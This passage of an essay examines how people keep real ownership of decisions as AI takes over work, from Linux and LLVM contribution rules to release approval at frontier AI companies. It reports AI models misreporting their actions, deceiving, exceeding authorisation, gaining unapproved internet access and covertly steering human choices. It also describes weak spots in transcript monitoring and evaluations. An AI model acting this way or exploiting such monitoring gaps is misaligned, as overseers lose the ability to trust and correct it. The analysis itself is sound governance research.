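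The count also doesn't measure how many good applications reviewers wrongly refuse. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so the authority must track both figures. A score of 12 out of 20 shows how often reviewers correct errors, but not whether they can justify their decisions. To learn whether reviewers own their reasons, a manager could pick a few files each week and ask the reviewer to explain the decisions to a colleague playing the applicant.

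The authority might do better to stop reviewing every file. Its director could take policy ownership of the ordinary cases, and reviewers could spend 30 minutes on each of the day's 40 most unusual or disputed files. That would take 20 hours a day, or just under three reviewers, and give those files almost four times as much attention. The authority would then have to admit that it decides the other 160 automatically and provide whatever safeguards the law requires.

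### Objections

Any of these designs can turn into paperwork without judgment. Lumbroso concedes that a form whose fields nobody checks is "a stamp with more boxes". Language models make this worse because they can fill in a rationale, a confidence level and a falsifier in seconds. An organisation with little time would do better to keep a short file and question people about it than a long one that nobody opens.

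Delay can also do harm. If the clinic's boiler fails in January, a manager should close the building that night and write down her reasons the next day. In other cases the design is meant to cause delay, and Crootof and colleagues list slowing a system down among the roles a human can play. The acceptable delay should depend mostly on how hard the decision would be to reverse.

Records of how people work can be used to monitor them. Ye describes a study of Chinese newsrooms in which journalists hid their use of AI because colleagues might think they were lazy. Detailed logs could lead such people to use private tools that leave no record. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, has designed a trial that randomly assigns reviewers to no AI help, open-ended help or more structured help. It will log only volunteers, recording everything they type under random codes instead of names.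 An employer could similarly plant errors to test the process as a whole and promise not to use the results in anyone's appraisal, but it would then be harder to identify a reviewer who never reads the files.

Loss of skill is the hardest objection to answer, because every design here relies on people who can tell good reasons from bad ones. Crootof and colleagues include "skill fade" among the known problems of automation. Shabad adds that junior staff traditionally learned judgment by doing the analysis that machines now do. In a 2025 study of Polish clinics, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the clinics began using AI for other patients. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, but the fall is large enough to worry about.

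The health authority could have each reviewer decide one application a day without an AI summary. If that takes 30 minutes instead of eight, the four reviewers together would spend about an extra hour and a half a day, more than they now spend on planted errors. The authority would need to hire a fifth person part-time or drop some of its other checks.

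## Practice in software projects and AI companies

Open-source software projects already use some of these designs. Anyone can submit a change to a project's code, and experienced developers called *maintainers* decide what to accept. Many contributors now write their changes with AI, so the projects have had to specify which jobs a person must still do. AI companies have the same problem on a larger scale. They use their own models to write code, run experiments and test the next model, and somebody still has to decide whether to release it.

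### A signature that a machine may not give

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone. Anyone who proposes a change, called a *patch*, must add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name. By adding it, they certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it. Each maintainer who passes the patch on adds a line too, so the finished change names the people who handled it.

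The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line to a patch, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person submitting the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that its licence is compatible, sign off and take full responsibility.

The sign-off began as a legal device, and it is better evidence of where code came from than of whether anyone understood it. A contributor can truthfully certify that he has the right to submit a fix he couldn't explain. Contributors also have a duty to review AI-generated code, but the sign-off doesn't show how carefully they did so, or whether they did so at all.

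The rules for finding bugs also separate preparing a patch from sending it. An AI assistant must try to reproduce the bug, write a fix and test it. It must state what it could not build or test, which keeps that qualification with the patch. It must then leave the result for a person to review, and it may never send anything itself.

Contributors also disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" tag. An earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation called for the tag to include the name of the tool and the model version. In July 2026, Brauner (2026) proposed in *coding-assistants* that contributors write just "LLM", because he thought the names were free advertising for software companies and almost useless to readers. The names might have helped maintainers find a particular model's patches if it turned out to make the same subtle mistake repeatedly.

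Brauner's patch shows how the system divides the work. It lists him as the author, three other people as reviewers, and Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, as the person who signed off after him. A reader from outside the project can tell what each person did.

### Contributors who can answer questions

LLVM is a software project that develops tools for building compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a computer can run. Contributors may use any tools they like, but they must read and review everything a language model generates before asking anyone else to look at it. The contributor is always the author and should be able to answer questions about the work during review.

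Suppose a contributor submits an AI-written change that makes certain loops run faster, and a maintainer asks what happens when a loop has nothing to process. The contributor is in much the same position as the board member facing the night nurse, except that this question comes before the decision, from someone who knows the subject and can refuse the change. The policy also discourages contributors from simply passing such questions to a language model, and strongly recommends that they write their own description of the change, including anything they are unsure about.

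Of the rules so far, this one probably comes closest to requiring justificatory ownership, but LLVM's main reason for it is more practical. Reviewing code takes maintainers' time, so each contribution has to be worth more to the project than the time spent reviewing it. LLVM calls a contribution that isn't "extractive". A maintainer who suspects a violation posts a standard reply asking why the change is valuable enough to review. If the contributor doesn't improve the change, the maintainer can ask moderators to lock the conversation.

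These penalties mostly address wasted time. Someone who submits an excellent one-line fix without understanding it may never be asked a difficult question about it. This may be acceptable for a compiler, since other developers can read the whole change, test it and reverse it later. A hospital board can't reverse a closure as easily once the night staff have found other jobs.

LLVM also bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval. The project council has made one exception, for a bot that maintains some of the project's build files, after considering a written proposal. This is a small example of policy ownership. LLVM forbids using AI to fix the simple problems it sets aside for newcomers, because newcomers learn the code by fixing them. This partly addresses the worry that people who stop doing the work will lose the skill to judge it.

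The wording about human review was already in a draft in January 2026, when Kleckner (2026) told other developers in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* that the project council had reacted positively.

### Do contributors follow the rules?

Compliance is difficult to measure. Sasha Levin, who wrote the Linux rules, promised to document the developers' consensus but did not commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). If a contributor uses AI and omits the tag disclosing it, the patch may look like any other. Counting tags would therefore miss undisclosed use and wouldn't show whether anyone had read the code.

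In the peer-review trial at ICML, more than a fifth of the surveyed reviewers who were forbidden to use language models admitted using one, which is a reason for caution. Software contributors may behave better because maintainers can question them, or worse because many are strangers to the project.

Companies can give orders, while volunteer projects mostly rely on trust. The press reported in 2026 that Amazon had begun requiring senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes. If the reports are right, the rule adds a reviewer who probably knows the system well, but whether that helps depends on how many changes each senior engineer has to read.

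### Who approves a new AI model

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies for managing the most serious risks of their models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The policies METR studied define dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon, that require stronger safeguards.

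OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, assigns responsibilities fairly clearly. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the leadership ratifies and the committee monitors. But the leaders who approve the risk also run the company that wants to sell the model, so the people proposing a release and the people ratifying it are less separate than Fama and Jensen would recommend. This makes the board committee more important. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release.

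OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds a written justification for accepting the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The justification must include foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold, which is very close to Lumbroso's falsifier. OpenAI also decides in advance which test results would suggest that a model has become more dangerous. The final determination is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so the people making it have a lot of discretion.

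Approval used to matter mainly at release, but in September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing any training run in which a leading model learns from rewards (reinforcement learning). Ideally this documentation would be a *safety case*, as used in aviation, which is a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still writing the framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was also revising the Preparedness Framework, so some of these arrangements may change.

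Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff wrote reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final decision and shared it with the board before going ahead. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but the version that took effect in July 2026 still leaves the most consequential decisions to people, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

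Google DeepMind's 2025 framework allowed the release of a model that had reached a critical capability level only if a corporate governance body found its safety case adequate. The framework named several internal councils that could make this judgement, so an outsider can learn that a council decides, but not necessarily which one decided in a particular case.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The decision received unusually wide coverage, including *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

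OpenAI gave some of its reasons for not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also fell short in telling users what it had done. In some tests it gave an inaccurate account of its actions, and it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model was less inclined to give up on hard tasks, but that this improvement wasn't enough.

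These statements partly show how OpenAI judged the model. It decided that greater persistence didn't make up for failures in obedience and honesty, and Jain openly described this as a trade-off. A customer who would have preferred the more persistent model at least knows which judgment to dispute.

Both news accounts omit much of the reasoning, including how often the model exceeded its instructions, what rate OpenAI would have accepted, who recommended shelving the model, who made the decision and whether anybody disagreed. A good decision file would include a finding such as "exceeded its instructions in 4% of test tasks, against a limit of 1%" (invented figures) and the result that would allow a release. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* named the model as one the company had held back, and described safety reviews that models must pass at each stage.

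An outsider also can't be sure that the stated reasons were the only ones. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny at the time because its agents had got into other organisations' systems, and another incident soon after a launch would have been very damaging. Safety and reputation both favoured the same decision, so it reveals little about what OpenAI would do if they conflicted. The decision is still some evidence that the approvers had real authority, because they turned down a valuable product about a month before its planned release.

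### Execution, review and decision-making

Pistillo and colleagues use the word *handoff* for the gradual delegation of AI research and development to AI agents inside the companies. They divide it into three parts. *Execution* covers work such as writing research code and producing training data. *Review* covers watching the agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their work. *Decision-making* includes choosing what to research (direction-setting) and authorising major steps such as an expensive training run or a release.

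They find that AI does almost all of the execution and is quickly taking over review. Decision-making has shifted to AI the least. People still set the broad direction of research and make the consequential "go/no-go" decisions.

The report's opening summary is more alarming than the finding in its body that people still make decisions about safety and deployment. The summary cites a rapid rise in the share of research that AI leads as evidence that companies are increasingly handing off these decisions. But when Anthropic reports that its model Claude "leads" a piece of work, it means that Claude does most of the task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the output. This is a lot of delegation, but it isn't evidence that Claude approves releases. The finding in the body of the report has better support.

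Direction-setting may be the part of the process to watch most closely. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful job left for a person was setting the direction. If agents also chose the direction, people could go on approving every release while the agents decided which models existed and which of their risks had been studied. The approvers could then choose only among the options presented to them.

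### Where the figures come from

Three numbers from the Apollo report are likely to travel without their explanations. All of them originate with Anthropic.

| Figure | Where Anthropic published it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 90% of merged code | Its announcement of two new models in November 2026 | Who wrote the code that went into Anthropic's codebase |
| Claude "led" 26% of AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | A report by the Anthropic Institute, its in-house research group, on the pace of AI development | How much of the work Claude did with only general supervision |
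| People read about 50 of roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week | The same report and its August 2026 risk report | How much of the monitoring people did themselves |

The share of code written by AI has risen quickly. Anthropic said in an earlier report, *When AI builds itself*, that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. According to The Decoder, that report put the share of code written by AI at more than 80%. As with the clinic's summary, the amount a machine wrote doesn't show who made the important choices, but it does affect how carefully people can check the work. Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If they had spent the same number of hours reviewing it, each line would have received about an eighth of the attention. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that its teams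 "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

The 26% figure depends on how raters classify the work, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models as the raters. Anthropic also says that Claude doesn't work fully autonomously in any category the company measured.

The transcripts record what AI agents did while working inside Anthropic. Automated monitors flag one or two in every thousand as possibly harmful. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50 a week, or one in 2,000 of those flagged. These figures imply a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read at most one in a million. They cover only the company's most-used internal platform.

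This is a measure of monitoring, though it could easily be mistaken for a measure of authorisation. The people who read the 50 transcripts are looking for misbehaviour, not deciding whether to release a model. The chief executive could have excellent reasons for a release without reading any of the transcripts, and reading all 50 would not guarantee good reasons. But anyone who approves a release because the model has behaved well inside the company is relying on the monitors.

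How much people can learn from 50 transcripts depends on the filter. Suppose one in every thousand flagged transcripts contains a serious problem, or 100 a week. Reviewers who picked 50 flagged transcripts at random would have only about a 5% chance of seeing at least one of them (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). A good filter could make that chance much higher by putting the worst cases at the top. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate the steps in which AI summarises the flagged material and people review it.

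### When AI also prepares the evidence

Release decisions rest on evaluations, and Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents now help to produce them. The agents generate test data, build simulated settings to test a new model in, and filter, summarise and analyse the results. Senior staff may therefore decide whether to release a model using a document that a similar model helped to write.

Qualifications can be lost here, as they were at the hospital. For instance, "we found no deception in these 200 tests" can become "the model is not deceptive".

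The systems may also share weaknesses. Three independent reviewers who each miss a flaw 10% of the time will all miss it in one case in a thousand. If the reviewers are copies of one model and always miss the same flaws, that rises to one case in ten. Companies that use AI at every stage could therefore have many layers of checking but very little extra protection. Pistillo and colleagues note that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee.

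The tested model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. In one experiment, researchers deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, or to pursue goals its developers didn't want. Standard evaluations failed to distinguish it from the company's ordinary models. Human evaluators would also have trouble detecting such a model, but replacing them with AI removes one of the few sources of a different perspective.

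In its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, the company acted on internal tests that had found deceptive behaviour. Because the tests produced inconvenient findings, the testing process works at least some of the time, though the case can't show how many problems the tests missed.

An approver can own the reasons for a release without running the evaluations herself. But she should be able to see the raw results of the tests that matter most, know which steps AI carried out, and have someone who can vouch for those steps. For the most important claims, that person should probably have used a method that doesn't depend on the model under test or closely related models.

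### The case for automation

The companies have good reasons to automate monitoring. If a person took five minutes to read each transcript, reading the 100,000 flagged transcripts would take more than 8,300 hours a week, or about 208 people working full time. Reading all 50 million or more would take over 100,000 people, which is impractical. An imperfect automated monitor that checks every transcript may also catch much more than a careful person who reads 50.

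Companies also want speed. Once agents do most of the work, the remaining human steps take up most of the time. Anthropic reports that around 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for human input, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside the company. Suppose people spend two weeks of a ten-week project reviewing. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would go only five times faster unless the review changed too. Each company also fears that a competitor that shortens the review will gain a lasting lead.

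Pistillo and colleagues warn that this pressure will eventually affect the decisions themselves. Their worst case is a misaligned agent that influences the training and testing of its successor, so that each generation is more capable and less trustworthy than the last. They say the companies expect to complete the handoff between 2027 and 2028, though this forecast may prove too early or too late.

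The companies share part of Apollo's concern. Anthropic has asked for a way to slow or pause AI development worldwide that each side could verify, and OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely. They disagree with Apollo more about whether outsiders should see in detail what they are delegating than about the danger. Faster automation is easier to defend for execution, where tests can catch many errors, than for authorisation. A company makes few release decisions, so letting people spend another week on each would probably add little time compared with the months automation saves elsewhere.

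Human control can be slow when speed matters. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model in training obtained internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but somebody still has to decide to give the order. As with the clinic's broken boiler, it would make sense to let whoever is on duty act first and write down the reasons afterwards.

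### What companies could disclose

Pistillo and colleagues want a US government centre for AI standards to develop common reporting rules. For authorisation, they propose that each company list the decisions it reserves for people, such as large training runs, internal deployments and any weakening of the oversight of agents. It is unclear which decisions the companies are committed to reserving for people. Anthropic, for example, has told investors that it is considering human approval of "certain decisions" but hasn't said which.

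They also want companies to report any case in which an agent made a reserved decision, and to show how they ensure that approvers form their own judgment. One measure would be the share of flawed proposals, planted as tests, that approvers override. In 86% of cases in an Anthropic trial they cite, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have chosen the same option unaided.

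The list of reserved decisions would be the easiest of these to produce and perhaps the most useful, because employees and regulators could then ask who made a particular decision. Testing the approvers would be harder because, like a hospital board, they make few decisions, and senior staff who know about the test may read more carefully than usual.

Outside assessors could examine what a company won't publish. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including METR and Apollo. Apollo therefore has an interest in the demand for this kind of work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

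Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing evidence affects what readers can judge.
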